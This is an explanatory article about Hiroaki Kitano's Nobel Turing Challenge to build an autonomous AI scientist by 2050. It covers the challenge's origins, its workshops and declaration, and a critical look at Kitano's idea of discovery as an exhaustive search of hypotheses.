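# The Nobel Turing Challenge: an AI scientist capable of Nobel-level discoveries by 2050

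## Where the challenge came from and what it asks

The Nobel Turing Challenge is to build, by 2050, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does scientific research largely on its own and makes discoveries of the kind that win Nobel Prizes. Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist and Sony executive, proposed the challenge. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he described the aim as "developing AI Scientists capable of autonomously carrying out research", in order "to make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

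Kitano uses "AI Scientist" to mean a collection of software and hardware modules that work together, probably a large one, rather than a single program. Laboratories have long had automation, meaning equipment that carries out steps without human hands. An AI Scientist would also need the autonomy to form its own hypotheses, learn from the results and from the people around it, and decide much of what to do next.

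Kitano came to biology from computing. His 1991 doctoral thesis was on speech translation with massively parallel methods, and he later took up systems biology, which studies how large numbers of genes, proteins and cells behave together as a network. When the 2021 article came out, he was chief executive of Sony AI and Sony Computer Science Laboratories and a professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), according to the biography in Sony AI's *Dr. Hiroaki Kitano’s Vision Behind a New Grand Challenge* (2021). He was also the founding president of the RoboCup Federation, which organises a robot football competition. RoboCup explains much about the form of the Nobel Turing Challenge.

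### A line of grand challenges

A grand challenge is a hard goal that anyone can understand and that researchers state in public to give their field a direction. Kitano (2016) first proposed a prize-winning machine in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, which opens its case with the history of such goals in AI. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It won through the computing power to search millions of moves, a vast store of past games, and a learned method of scoring each move. Early AI researchers had widely expected that a chess machine would need heuristics, rules of thumb like those of a strong player, because there are far too many lines of play to work through. IBM then built Watson, which beat human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The show's questions are in ordinary English and can cover any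 subject, so Watson ran many different kinds of inference in parallel and weighed the results by probability.

Kitano mentioned computer Go in one sentence in 2016. By 2021, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had become a leading example in his argument that a machine could search through scientific hypotheses much as it searches through moves. Go has on the order of 10^170 possible positions. AlphaGo learned from records of human games, improved by playing against itself, and chose moves by searching a tree of possible continuations.

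Kitano and several colleagues launched an earlier grand challenge, RoboCup, in 1997. Its aim is to produce, by 2050, a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the most recent winners of the FIFA World Cup. In 2016 Kitano argued for RoboCup by citing its by-products. KIVA Systems, a maker of automated warehouse equipment that Amazon bought in 2012, grew largely out of technology developed by Cornell University's RoboCup team. Rescue crews used robots from RoboCup's disaster league at the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others later went to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for surveillance. Kitano chose these examples to recommend a programme he had helped found, and he doesn't estimate what the same effort would have produced without the football goal. They do show that he expects a grand challenge to produce useful technology along the way,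 whether or not anyone reaches the goal.

The Nobel Turing Challenge has the same target year as RoboCup, 2050. Kitano gives no forecast or calculation to support that date in the 2021 article, so it is probably a distant goal to work towards, like RoboCup's. In notes for an October 2023 workshop, which the Swedish research programme WASP (2024) put online, the challenge's organisers proposed a Nobel-Turing Federation and named the RoboCup federation as its inspiration. But chess, *Jeopardy!* and football have scores that settle who won, while a Nobel Prize depends on a committee's judgement, so it is much harder to tell when the new challenge has been met.

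### The Turing test and language models

The other half of the name refers to Alan Turing. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a practical test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025) covers the paper's anniversary.

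In 2016 Kitano wrote that grand challenges such as his stand in "sharp contrast" to the Turing test, because they aim at superhuman ability, whereas a machine passes the test by giving humanlike replies in conversation. He added that a machine need not make its discoveries the way a human scientist would. His article appeared in an issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 37, No. 1) with an editorial titled "Beyond the Turing Test". Most of the other contributors proposed replacements for the test or additions to it, including standardised school exams, questions about pictures, and a version for machines with bodies. The later use of "Turing" in the name of Kitano's own challenge therefore marks a shift of emphasis.

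Machines that converse fluently have since become common. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training it can answer questions, write computer code and summarise papers. An agent is a program built around such a model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools such as a search engine or laboratory equipment. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of an October 2025 *Nature* report, describes an agent called Coscientist, which the chemist Gabe Gomes and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University use to plan complex chemical reactions and run them on robotic equipment. Kitano does not discuss large language models in either of his articles, the second of which appeared more than a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The organisers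 of the October 2023 workshop made these models the first topic after his opening talk.

### From the 2016 article to the 2021 article

The 2016 proposal was narrower than the present challenge. Kitano asked for a system that could make "major scientific discoveries in biomedical sciences", and he had in mind the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Other sciences could follow later.

Kitano started with biomedicine because he thought its material had become too much for the human mind to handle. Researchers publish over a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read. The papers also omit details. Kitano gives the example of a sentence from a yeast study about a protein that exports a complex of two others from the cell nucleus. A reader cannot learn from it where the complex goes or where the exporting protein is located. Biologists fill such gaps from their own knowledge, each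 a little differently. Doctors sort diseases into coarse categories, and he cites a survey of rare diseases in which almost 40 per cent of initial diagnoses were wrong. Results that disagree with the majority may be errors or the first sign of something important. Under these conditions, he argued, discovery remains a "cottage industry" that has yet to have its industrial revolution.

These are all good reasons to want better tools, even if no machine ever comes near a Nobel Prize, but they provide no basis for a target date. Kitano's 2016 article did not set one or use the phrase "Nobel Turing Challenge", and it mentioned 2050 only as RoboCup's target. The abstract of his talk *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), online since November of that year, also limited the goal to biomedicine and did not include the name or a target year.

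By 2020, a version of the name and the 2050 deadline were both in use. The organisers later counted a London meeting that year as the first Nobel-Turing workshop, and the US Federal Laboratory Consortium announced a webinar for 20 October 2020 on the "Nobel Turing Initiative", by Ayodeji Coker of the Office of Naval Research Global. The announcement, *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), describes the goal as an AI system that makes Nobel-quality discoveries "at a level comparable, and possibly superior, to the best human scientists" by 2050. A group at the Alan Turing Institute in London used almost the same words in a statement that appears in the University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024). It is uncertain when Kitano first used the present name. Chronicle.lu's *Nobel Turing Challenge* announces a lecture he was to give under that title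 in Luxembourg on 11 May, in a year that may be earlier than 2020.

*npj Systems Biology and Applications* published the second article on 18 June 2021. Kitano is the journal's editor-in-chief. He declared this in the article and stated that he took no part in the review or the decision to publish. The article is a proposal and contains no experimental results of his own, so the conflict of interest matters less than it would if he were reporting data. Still, publication in a journal he edits is only weak evidence that other scientists endorse the programme.

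The goal in this article covers all of science. Kitano writes about chemistry, materials and mathematics as well as biology, although his plan of work is still biological and would begin with the molecular mechanisms behind processes in the cell. The goal now has a target date of 2050. Comparison with people, which he set aside in 2016, is now central. Kitano wants top-level science "indistinguishable from the quality of that performed by the best human scientists", and he asks whether the machine could pass the Feigenbaum test, a variant of the Turing test for specialist fields. *When robots become researchers*, from his institute, OIST, describes the ambition as an AI scientist that wins a Nobel Prize without the judges realising that it is not human.

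Kitano also keeps his 2016 aim of a system that outperforms the best human scientists, and he leaves open whether it would make discoveries as they do or in its own way. A system could meet this standard and still fail to pass for a human scientist, because its results might go far beyond human work by a route no person would take.

Press accounts often treat the events of these five years as if they happened in one. Scientific American reports that Kitano called his proposal the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016 and gives no separate origin for the 2050 target. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) also dates the challenge to 2016 and adds that its purpose was "to offer a prize". The Manila Times (2024) dates the proposal under its present name to 2021, which matches the article but overlooks the earlier use of the name and the target date. The idea of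 a machine that makes Nobel-level discoveries in biomedicine does date from 2016.

The prize Semafor describes does not seem to exist. In their notes for 2023, the organisers only raised the idea of an annual award for AI systems, under the heading "A Prize?". Two years later, Scientific American still listed funding for such a prize among the questions that participants discuss at their meetings.

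### Two goals and a symbol

Kitano divides the task into two goals in the 2021 article. The first is a highly autonomous AI Scientist that does research and makes discoveries at scale. The second is an AI Scientist that makes strategic choices about what to study and can explain a discovery's value, the methods and reasoning behind it, and its applications and social implications, in publications and by other means.

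A machine could make some progress towards the first goal while achieving almost none of the second. Kitano's examples are Adam and Eve, two laboratory robots that test hypotheses about yeast genes and candidate drugs. He classes them as highly automated but not autonomous, because people designed both the problem and the process in detail. He also wants the machine to work on open-ended problems. Rediscovering what scientists already know, or imitating how they are supposed to think, would not meet the challenge as he describes it.

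Neither goal includes the prize itself. Kitano calls it a "symbolic target" for the level of discovery, useful because it "triggers inspiration and controversy", and he sees the project's value in machines that make discoveries continuously, with or without an award. He claims only that some of the discoveries AI Scientists make should be worthy of a Nobel Prize or more, not that they would make all major discoveries or find everything there is to find.

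## The workshops, sponsors and organisers

Two overlapping groups have run the meetings on the Nobel Turing Challenge. Kitano's institutions in Japan count an online meeting in April 2022 as the first workshop, while the organisers of a 2023 workshop in Sweden count a London meeting in 2020. Ross King of Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Cambridge, whose team built the laboratory robots Adam and Eve, is the leading figure in the Swedish group. King and Kitano have worked with both groups, so the different starting points probably reflect separate hosts and budgets rather than a disagreement.

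### London and the US Navy, 2020

Little about the London workshop is public. WASP's *Workshop Structure*, the organisers' notes for the later meeting in Sweden, calls the London format successful and proposes to copy its mix of plenary discussions and small breakout groups. It identifies the London workshop only by city and year, and no report of the workshop's conclusions seems to be available.

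The idea reached a wider audience in October 2020. The software consultancy Thoughtworks held an online symposium on 10 and 11 October, where King spoke first and Kitano also spoke. Thoughtworks' *Notable luminaries debated the possibility of AI winning the Nobel Prize* (2020) quotes King's hope that AI would one day "make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize". On 20 October, Ayodeji Coker of the Office of Naval Research Global, which connects the US Navy with research abroad, gave a webinar on the "Nobel Turing Initiative". The Federal Laboratory Consortium described machines that could make discoveries alone or "collaborate with other human and machine scientists".

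The goals of the Navy's initiative and the Alan Turing Institute's programme share wording, which suggests that the two had a common origin. Kitano listed the institute among his affiliations in 2021, and a workshop programme listed King under its name in 2022. The Office of Naval Research may have paid for some of the institute's work, but the webinar announcement lists no grant, budget or partner.

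### The series from Japan

The workshop of 21 and 22 April 2022 took place on Zoom. Its organisers were OIST, in Okinawa, and the Systems Biology Institute in Tokyo, which Kitano heads. OIST's *The 1st Workshop on Nobel Turing Challenge* lists eleven speakers, including Kitano, King, Shane Gu of Google Brain and Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, Japan's large public research institute.

Three of the five talks on the second day were about extracting hypotheses from published text. Like Kitano, the organisers doubted that published papers were reliable. They wanted software that could extract knowledge from the papers, check it and keep several competing versions until an experiment showed which was right. They also wanted to choose high-impact targets for this software, which may be why the programme ended with a biologist's talk on the causes of ageing.

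The next workshop took place on 1 November 2022 at RIKEN's campus in Kobe and online, with room for 50 people on site. By then the organisers called themselves the Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative. OIST's *Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative (NTCI)* lists RIKEN, OIST and the Systems Biology Institute as supporters. Five of the 14 speakers had also spoken in April. The new speakers included Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, who builds software that plans data analyses and tests hypotheses, and the roboticist Hod Lipson of Columbia University. Participants in Kobe could tour RIKEN's robotic biology laboratory.

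The series then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 11 and 12 July 2023. The university was the main sponsor, with further support from the Systems Biology Institute. Researchers could now present contributed talks and posters, and Carnegie Mellon University's *3rd Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* (2023) shows a wider range of participants than before. One panel included people from the equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific and other companies, and a scientist from the US Air Force Research Laboratory gave a plenary talk. The second day consisted of posters and tours of two automated laboratories. Few people seem to have watched the recordings afterwards. On the page that hosts them, *3rd Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*, three contributed talks had three plays, one play and none, though people may have watched them elsewhere.

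### Rånäs Castle, October 2023

The most ambitious meeting took place at Rånäs Castle, near Stockholm, from 3 to 6 October 2023. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) hosted it as the first of its Wallenberg Advanced Scientific Forums. According to WASP, the organising committee consisted of King, Kitano, Rocío Mercado of Chalmers and Bengt Nordén, a Chalmers chemist and former chair of the Nobel committee for chemistry. Through Nordén, the workshop had a personal but not an official link to the prize.

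Before the event, Chalmers University of Technology's *Nobel laureates and AI experts come together to shape the future* named three prominent guests. Stefan Hell won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for microscopy that can show details too small for ordinary light microscopes, and Arieh Warshel won it for computer models of chemical reactions. Edward Feigenbaum won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and proposed the test that Kitano cites. The announcement shows that the organisers expected all three but does not prove that they came, and WASP's own programme does not list participants.

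The organisers' notes list the questions they planned to raise but not the participants' answers. The organisers found the success of language models surprising, because the models have no explicit model of the world and no direct contact with it. But they also wrote that the models had read "the whole scientific literature" and found connections that people had missed. They proposed combining the models with laboratory equipment and with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit facts and logical rules. At Rånäs the organisers treated extracting knowledge from papers as something machines could already partly do, whereas the online workshop eighteen months earlier had treated it as a main obstacle.

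In the notes, the organisers also argued that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, were "not necessarily a problem", since physical experiments test what is true in science. This is reasonable for a hypothesis about, say, the function of a yeast gene, because an experiment can show that it is wrong. But an experiment won't necessarily reveal that the model invented a reference or misdescribed its own data. Experiments also take time and money, so a model that produces mostly false hypotheses could use up a laboratory's capacity.

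Another session was about whether research of Nobel quality differs in kind from ordinary research. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, which solves puzzles within an accepted framework, from the rare revolutions that replace the framework. If prize-winning work is revolutionary in this sense, a machine that gets steadily better at normal science might never produce it. The organisers offered chess as the alternative, presumably because chess programs went from weak play to championship play by doing the same thing better. They also asked, in two separate sessions, whether the challenge requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work. If AGI is necessary, laboratory robots and scientific databases will not be enough, and the outcome depends largely on AI research outside the group's control.

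The remaining sessions covered law, ethics, laboratories and money. Patent law assumes a human inventor, so the organisers asked how it should treat an invention by a machine. They listed developing biological or chemical weapons agents among the possible misuses, and asked whether people could control AI agents that interact without supervision. They expected teams of human and AI scientists to outperform either alone "for the foreseeable future".

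The notes on funding contain mostly questions, and the ideas they list are not commitments from funders. The organisers planned separate discussions of Swedish and EU, American and Japanese money, with entries including "A possible US NSF initiative?" (referring to the National Science Foundation) and "Japanese initiative?". They suggested that a large company or a foundation might pay for the annual AI prize they had in mind. They noted that Alfred Nobel's will reserves his prizes for "persons", so a machine would need a separate prize, and they thought Sweden was the fitting place for it.

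### The Stockholm Declaration

Participants at Rånäs decided to prepare a statement on the ethical use of AI in science, which became *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, by King, Kitano and colleagues. Its signatories say they believe AI can fully automate groundbreaking science, "even achievements worthy of a Nobel Prize", by 2050. This is a stronger claim than Kitano's goal of a highly autonomous system. It is also hard to reconcile with the expectation in the workshop notes that mixed teams would do best for the foreseeable future, though the organisers may not have been thinking as far ahead as 2050.

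The signatories pledge to be transparent and fair, respect privacy, and avoid bias and discrimination. They recognise a need for "rigorous oversight, accountability, and safeguards against potential misuse", and they commit to using AI in science against problems such as disease, climate change and food insecurity. The declaration doesn't state which experiments should require a person's approval, who would carry out the oversight or what would happen if a signatory broke the pledge. The workshop notes were more specific about the dangers.

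The signatories describe themselves in the opening sentence as an international alliance of scientists, policymakers and innovators. The four who signed are King, Kitano, the law professor Teresa Scassa and the computer scientist Stefan Kramer. They signed as individuals, and the text binds no university, company or government. It has moral force at most, which depends on how many other researchers follow it.

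### Meetings and money since 2023

Kitano gave a public lecture on the challenge at Oxford a month after Rånäs, according to *The Nobel Turing Challenge* (Oxford Department of Physics, 2023). The Japanese series resumed in Tokyo on 13 and 14 February 2024. The organisers were OIST, RIKEN, the Systems Biology Institute, the Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative and Link-J, a life-science network that also supplied the venue. The company Corundum Systems Biology and COI-NEXT, a Japanese programme for joint research by universities and industry, also supported the event.

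In OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* (2024), the organisers wrote that expectations for scientific discovery were "rapidly being renewed" now that anyone could use language models online. Talks by Sucheendra Palaniappan of the Systems Biology Institute reflect this change. In April 2022 he spoke about a platform for generating hypotheses from text. In Tokyo he spoke about using language models to collect findings from biomedical papers, translate laboratory procedures into machine-readable form, and make data analyses easier to reproduce. Other speakers covered protein structure, materials, humanoid laboratory robots and brain–machine interfaces, and a manga artist discussed his series about a society full of advanced AI.

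No fifth workshop seems to have followed by October 2026, but the Systems Biology Institute hosted a smaller India-Japan meeting in Tokyo on 24 and 25 March 2025. *Event Presentation* (2025), from one speaker's company, Epistra, confirms that it took place. Most of the abstracts in the institute's *Bridging Excellence in AI Science* (2025) are about tools for human researchers, such as software that finds information in papers or improves the conditions for growing cells. One speaker called his talk "Researchers Break Ground, AI Is Just the Shovel", which is close to the opposite of what the challenge proposes. Natalia Polouliakh of Sony Computer Science Laboratories did describe her team's work as participation in the challenge. For a decade, the team had been building software to find the effects of toxic chemicals on genes.

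Academic Jobs' *Indo-Japan AI for Science* (2026) reports that a perspective article on the meeting's lessons appeared on 22 April 2026 in *npj Systems Biology and Applications*, the journal that published Kitano's 2021 proposal. Perspective articles set out opinions and plans, so this one records the community's thinking rather than a scientific result of the challenge.

Organisations outside the Nobel Turing workshops now fund similar machines. The British research agency ARIA has put £6 million into nine-month projects that will test whether AI systems can plan and run real experiments. ARIA's *AI Scientist* lists work on Alzheimer's drugs, cancer vaccines and display materials by teams in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. The workshops' sponsors, by contrast, are known to have supported only the meetings themselves. The Alan Turing Institute has kept an interest in the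 subject as part of a broader programme. Its *Turing AI for Science* (2026) announces a one-day conference in London on 31 March 2026, with autonomous researchers on the agenda alongside weather forecasting, fusion energy and several other topics.

### Japan's Moonshot programme

The challenge came closest to government policy in Japan. Moonshot is a state programme that funds research towards ambitious long-term goals, and Kitano sat on the panel that advised the Cabinet Office on what those goals should be. In *ビジョナリーからの提案* ("Proposals from the Visionaries"), Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues each proposed fields for the programme to focus on. Kitano attached a Japanese article he had published in March 2016, whose title translates as "The day AI wins the Nobel Prize, and the future of humanity".

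In this article, unlike in his English article of the same year, Kitano called for an AI that would make discoveries of Nobel level or higher by 2050. The deadline therefore dates from the original proposal, and press accounts that trace it to 2016 are right about that.

The panel paper shows that Kitano brought the idea to the government, but not that the government adopted it. Moonshot's eventual goals include a similar one, which is to develop, by 2050, AI robots that learn and act alongside people. That goal's targets include a robot system that discovers scientific principles. Kitano's influence on that wording is plausible but unproven. At the 2024 workshop in Tokyo, two speakers described research with Moonshot support, though neither project was an attempt to build an AI scientist. Tetsuya Ogata was developing general-purpose robots, and Ryota Kanai was using AI to improve brain–machine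 interfaces.

### A community without a competition

The people behind the challenge are a loose network of researchers who already worked on laboratory robots, machine learning or systems biology. Kitano and King provide most of the continuity between meetings, and Takahashi, Gu and Robert Murphy of Carnegie Mellon have appeared at several. The organisers' own institutions have hosted most of the meetings. In their notes for Rånäs, the organisers called the community "splintered". They wanted a Nobel-Turing Federation to share equipment, help form teams and coordinate funding across continents, but it does not appear to exist yet.

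RoboCup teams meet every year to play under common rules. Separate leagues for small robots, humanoids, simulated players and rescue machines let university groups take part long before anyone can build a team to face the human world champions. A team that loses learns that another design works better, and the organisers can make the rules harder as the robots improve. The organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge have created no comparable contest, and the tasks they listed for the federation did not include one. The annual prize would have come closest, but a jury would have had to compare, for instance, a new drug with a new theorem.

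Kitano had a reason to think a contest was less necessary here. In the Japanese article, he pointed out that football and chess are artificial tasks, so people must later find other uses for the technology, whereas work on an AI scientist can help biologists from the start. This advantage also weakens the challenge as an organisation, because a laboratory that builds a better research robot benefits whether or not it takes part, and so has little reason to join.

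Scientific contests are also possible where the answers are easy to check. At the 2024 workshop, Zhang Yang of the National University of Singapore described CASP, in which research groups predict the structures of proteins and the organisers compare the predictions with experimental results. About two-thirds of the predictions DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made there were as accurate as low-resolution experiments. Kitano had praised the DREAM Challenges, which test methods of analysing biological data, as a stable place for evaluation. Similar contests could cover parts of an AI scientist's work, such as choosing the next experiment or finding errors in a set of papers. They would give the field a regular comparison of methods, though they would not measure whether a machine can pick an important question.

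King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that progress towards the 2050 goal is "ahead of schedule". He may be right, given how quickly AI has improved, but he is one of the challenge's main organisers and his claim is hard to check. The challenge has no agreed milestones, and at Rånäs he and his colleagues were still asking which intermediate challenges to set.

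## Kitano's view: discovery as an exhaustive search

The organisers have set no milestones, but Kitano has published a detailed account of how an AI Scientist should make discoveries. The system would generate and test enormous numbers of hypotheses, including many that no scientist would think worth testing, and some of the results would prove important. Kitano treats discovery as a search of a question's hypothesis space, which contains every hypothesis that anyone could state about the question. He expects machines to succeed at this search for the same reasons they succeeded at chess and Go.

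### Why a machine might not need the right question

Kitano's argument starts from the obstacles that led him to choose biomedicine in 2016: too many papers, gaps in what they report, coarse categories of disease, and odd results that may be errors or discoveries. He compares the growing number of papers to the expansion of the universe. Biologists can no longer see everything their field has found, just as we cannot see regions of space that recede too fast for their light to reach us. He adds that scientists reason in words, and that the vagueness acceptable in everyday language does harm in biology. Observer's *This Scientist Thinks an A.I. Could Win a Nobel Prize by 2050* (2025) quotes his conclusion, after 30 years of research, that biological systems "may be too complex and vast" for human minds.

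A machine might avoid some of these limits. It could keep a result that contradicts the majority and test it later. It could also sort patients by many features at once and find small groups who need a particular treatment. But Kitano concedes that people might not understand what the new categories mean, so a doctor could have a more accurate diagnosis while understanding less about the reason for it.

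When Kitano presents the idea, scientists often ask whether a machine could have the intuition to ask the right question. He asks in return why the right question matters so much. Scientists have short careers, small budgets and competitors, so they can't pursue many wrong questions. When time and resources are abundant, a wrong question does little harm, and the number of hypotheses that a system can generate and test becomes critical. He thinks that a fast enough machine might even make scientific intuition "obsolete". In a TED talk, *AI as a Scientist Creating the Engine for Scientific Discovery*, he said that a human scientist has to "bet on a specific question", whereas AI "can ask every question".

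Other researchers have since made similar arguments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) gives the examples of theories of gravity, models of the early universe and combinations of interacting genes. In each case there are far more possibilities than people can examine. Intuition has led scientists to good ones, but it "leaves most of the landscape unexplored".

Kitano's case depends on how quickly the odds of a major discovery fall as the search moves away from hypotheses experts would choose, and he offers no estimate of that. As an invented example, suppose a scientist with good intuition can test 50 hypotheses in a career, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a major discovery. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. A machine without intuition might pick hypotheses with a chance of only 1 in 100,000 each, but if it tests a million of them,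 it is almost certain to succeed. If the odds are 1 in a billion, the same million tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of success.

### Searching without judging importance

In 2021 Kitano described ordinary science as value-driven, meaning that scientists choose the work that seems most likely to produce a significant discovery and care little about how many discoveries they make. He proposes an exploration-driven search instead, in which the machine tries to maximise the chance of making a discovery of any size. He argues that a broad enough search would still include the important problems.

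Kitano's precedent is the change in how biologists measure genes. They once studied only the few genes they already suspected were relevant. Microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and fast sequencing machines then let them measure nearly everything and look for patterns afterwards. They found things that few had been looking for, such as the many RNA molecules that don't carry instructions for making proteins. This is a good precedent for measurement, but it may not extend to hypotheses. A genome has a finite list of genes, and a single instrument can read them all together. Hypotheses about how genes act in combination are far more numerous, and many need their own experiments.

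The main benefit Kitano claims for exploration is that it could solve what he calls the over-the-horizon problem. A major discovery may depend on several minor ones, none of which looks promising. A search that follows only promising leads will stop before reaching the major discovery, just as a chess program that looks ten moves ahead will miss a trap on the eleventh. Kitano also expects major discoveries to come from joining distant fields, as the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 did, so he proposes a community of AI Scientists that each explore a different area and share their findings.

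Accidents can also take a search beyond its usual range. Hideki Shirakawa shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for plastics that conduct electricity. The work began when an intern in his laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of chemicals and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed the film, found the conditions that produced it reliably, and then worked with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger to make it conduct. Kitano wants machines to try such conditions on purpose, including concentrations 1,000 times higher or lower than usual. A machine could certainly test them more often than they occur by accident, but it would also have to recognise when an unexpected result was worth investigating, as Shirakawa did with the film.

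The number of hypotheses to test grows rapidly with each step of the search. If every result leads to 100 further hypotheses, a complete search has 10,000 to test at the second step and a million at the third, so even a huge increase in laboratory capacity would extend the search by only a few steps. Kitano accepts that an AI Scientist will have limited resources, and he considers how to sample the hypothesis space one of the most important research questions. Exhaustive search is therefore an aspiration in his writing. He also expects the institutions that fund these machines to direct them at problems the institutions care about. He foresees an AI Scientist both solving problems for its owners and exploring areas that look unpromising, and he expects more of the surprises to come from exploration.

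### Trees of hypotheses and rival bodies of knowledge

Kitano's machine would arrange its hypotheses in a tree, because most explanations in biology rest on other explanations. In his example, hypothesis 2 could explain a biological process alone, or hypotheses 3 and 4 could explain it together. Hypothesis 2 rests on molecular mechanisms 5 and 6, hypothesis 3 on mechanisms 6 and 7, and hypothesis 4 on mechanism 8. Mechanism 6 appears in both explanations. If both need it, one experiment that rules it out would rule out both explanations, so testing it early makes sense.

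In the full design, each position in the tree holds a whole set of hypotheses. A biologist might propose that one particular protein switches on a gene, while the machine would list every protein that could. It would then work backwards to find which sets it has to verify first and which data it needs. Some data would come from existing databases and the rest from automated experiments. Some processes, such as a cell flipping suddenly from one stable state to another, come from the behaviour of a whole network and don't break down into separate mechanisms. For these the machine would have to reconstruct the network and model how it changes over time, which Kitano considers harder.

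All of this depends on published knowledge that is partly wrong. Kitano's solution is to keep several versions of it. A knowledge graph is a network of statements, such as "protein X activates gene Y", with links between them. When a new finding contradicts the graph, the system splits it into two graphs, each consistent within itself, and goes on working with both. Further data can then have three effects:

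- The data may create another contradiction, and the system splits a graph again.
- The data may show that both sides were right under different conditions, and the system merges the two graphs. For instance, protein X might activate the gene in well-fed cells and suppress it in starved ones.
- The data may refute one version, and the system drops it.

The system would also record which assumptions each conclusion depends on, so that it can re-evaluate the conclusion when an assumption changes. Computer scientists have built such programs, called truth maintenance systems, for decades. The system would construct arguments for and against each claim. An argument against might be that the data are inaccurate or fabricated, or that the claim holds only in some circumstances. The system would treat a hypothesis that survives these arguments as the most probable so far, not as proven.

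This is one of the more attractive parts of the plan because it preserves minority findings that a human reviewer might throw out. But it can also become unmanageable. Thirty independent, unresolved disputes with two sides each would produce 2^30 consistent versions of biology, or more than a billion. A working system would have to store only one copy of what the versions share and use most of its computing power on the most probable ones.

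### The comparison with Go

Kitano's strongest evidence that brute force can work comes from games. Go has 10^170 positions and about 10^360 possible lines of play, yet AlphaGo beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is more important for his argument. It started from random moves, learned only from games against itself, with no records of human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo. Kitano concludes that AlphaGo had searched the possibilities close to human play, while AlphaGo Zero "explores an entire state space".

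That cannot be literally true. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, and no computer will ever visit 10^170 positions. AlphaGo Zero could play well because it learned to ignore almost all of them. Its neural network estimated which moves were worth considering and which side was likely to win, and these estimates guided the search. In Kitano's terms, this is a value-driven search. The program used no human examples, but it still needed a way to judge value, which it learned from the clear result at the end of every game. Go therefore shows that a machine can acquire something like intuition for itself when feedback is plentiful and unambiguous, but it gives much less support to searching without any sense of what is valuable.

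Kitano lists three differences between games and science. The hypothesis space of science is open-ended and possibly infinite. Scientific knowledge and data are often inaccurate, while a Go position can be described exactly. And testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment, which takes far more time and money than a simulated game. He believes all three are manageable. He would use the rival knowledge graphs to deal with inaccurate data, and smaller, faster and more automated laboratories to reduce the time and money that experiments take.

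Because the space of hypotheses is so large, Kitano would begin with those that propose a molecular mechanism for a given biological process. Everything in biology ultimately involves interactions between molecules, he argues, so a thorough catalogue of these interactions could provide the building blocks for larger explanations. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and a heavily automated laboratory might work through a good part of that list. But there are about 1.3 trillion groups of three, and most diseases involve more than three genes. An exhaustive search is therefore conceivable only for the simplest building blocks, and the machine would have to choose which larger combinations to test.

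Kitano anticipates the objection that brute force is too inefficient and that good science depends on good questions. He answers with examples from the history of AI. Early AI researchers said the same about chess, and they were wrong. In the 1990s, speech recognition programs built on hand-written rules lost to programs that learned statistical patterns from recordings. These examples should make anyone cautious about claiming that a task needs human insight. However, the programmers in these cases could easily check their programs' answers against the result of a game or a correct transcript. Kitano's argument applies best to the parts of science where checking is also easy, such as computer simulation and some of mathematics.

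Testing on this scale also produces false positives. Suppose a machine tests a million hypotheses of which 100 are true, and its experiments detect 80 per cent of the true ones and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the false ones. It will report 80 real findings and about 10,000 spurious ones. Repeating the experiments solves much of the problem. A second round on the positives leaves 64 real findings and about 100 spurious ones, and a third leaves about 51 real findings and one spurious one. Together, the two extra rounds add only about 1 per cent more experiments. But repetition works only if the errors are independent. A contaminated chemical or a flawed measurement would produce the same wrong answer every time.

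One of Kitano's own success stories suggests that such systems get results in practice without searching exhaustively. A robotic system looked for the best conditions for growing retinal cells from stem cells, among 200 million possible combinations of settings. To avoid testing most of them, it used Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment.

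### Yamanaka's four genes

Kitano's main example of discovery as search is the work of Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Yamanaka found that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell able to become almost any type of cell in the body. These induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, are now a basis of regenerative medicine. Kitano describes the work as a search of biological databases followed by optimisation through experiments, and he thinks future AI Scientists would be well suited to this kind of work.

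The numbers come from a 2006 paper in *Cell* by Kazutoshi Takahashi and Yamanaka. They suspected that the genes that keep embryonic stem cells in their embryonic state might also create that state, so they chose 24 candidates. They engineered mouse cells to survive a certain drug only if the cells had moved towards the embryonic state. No single gene worked, but all 24 together did. They then left out one gene at a time to see which were needed, and repeated this with the genes that seemed to matter until four remained.

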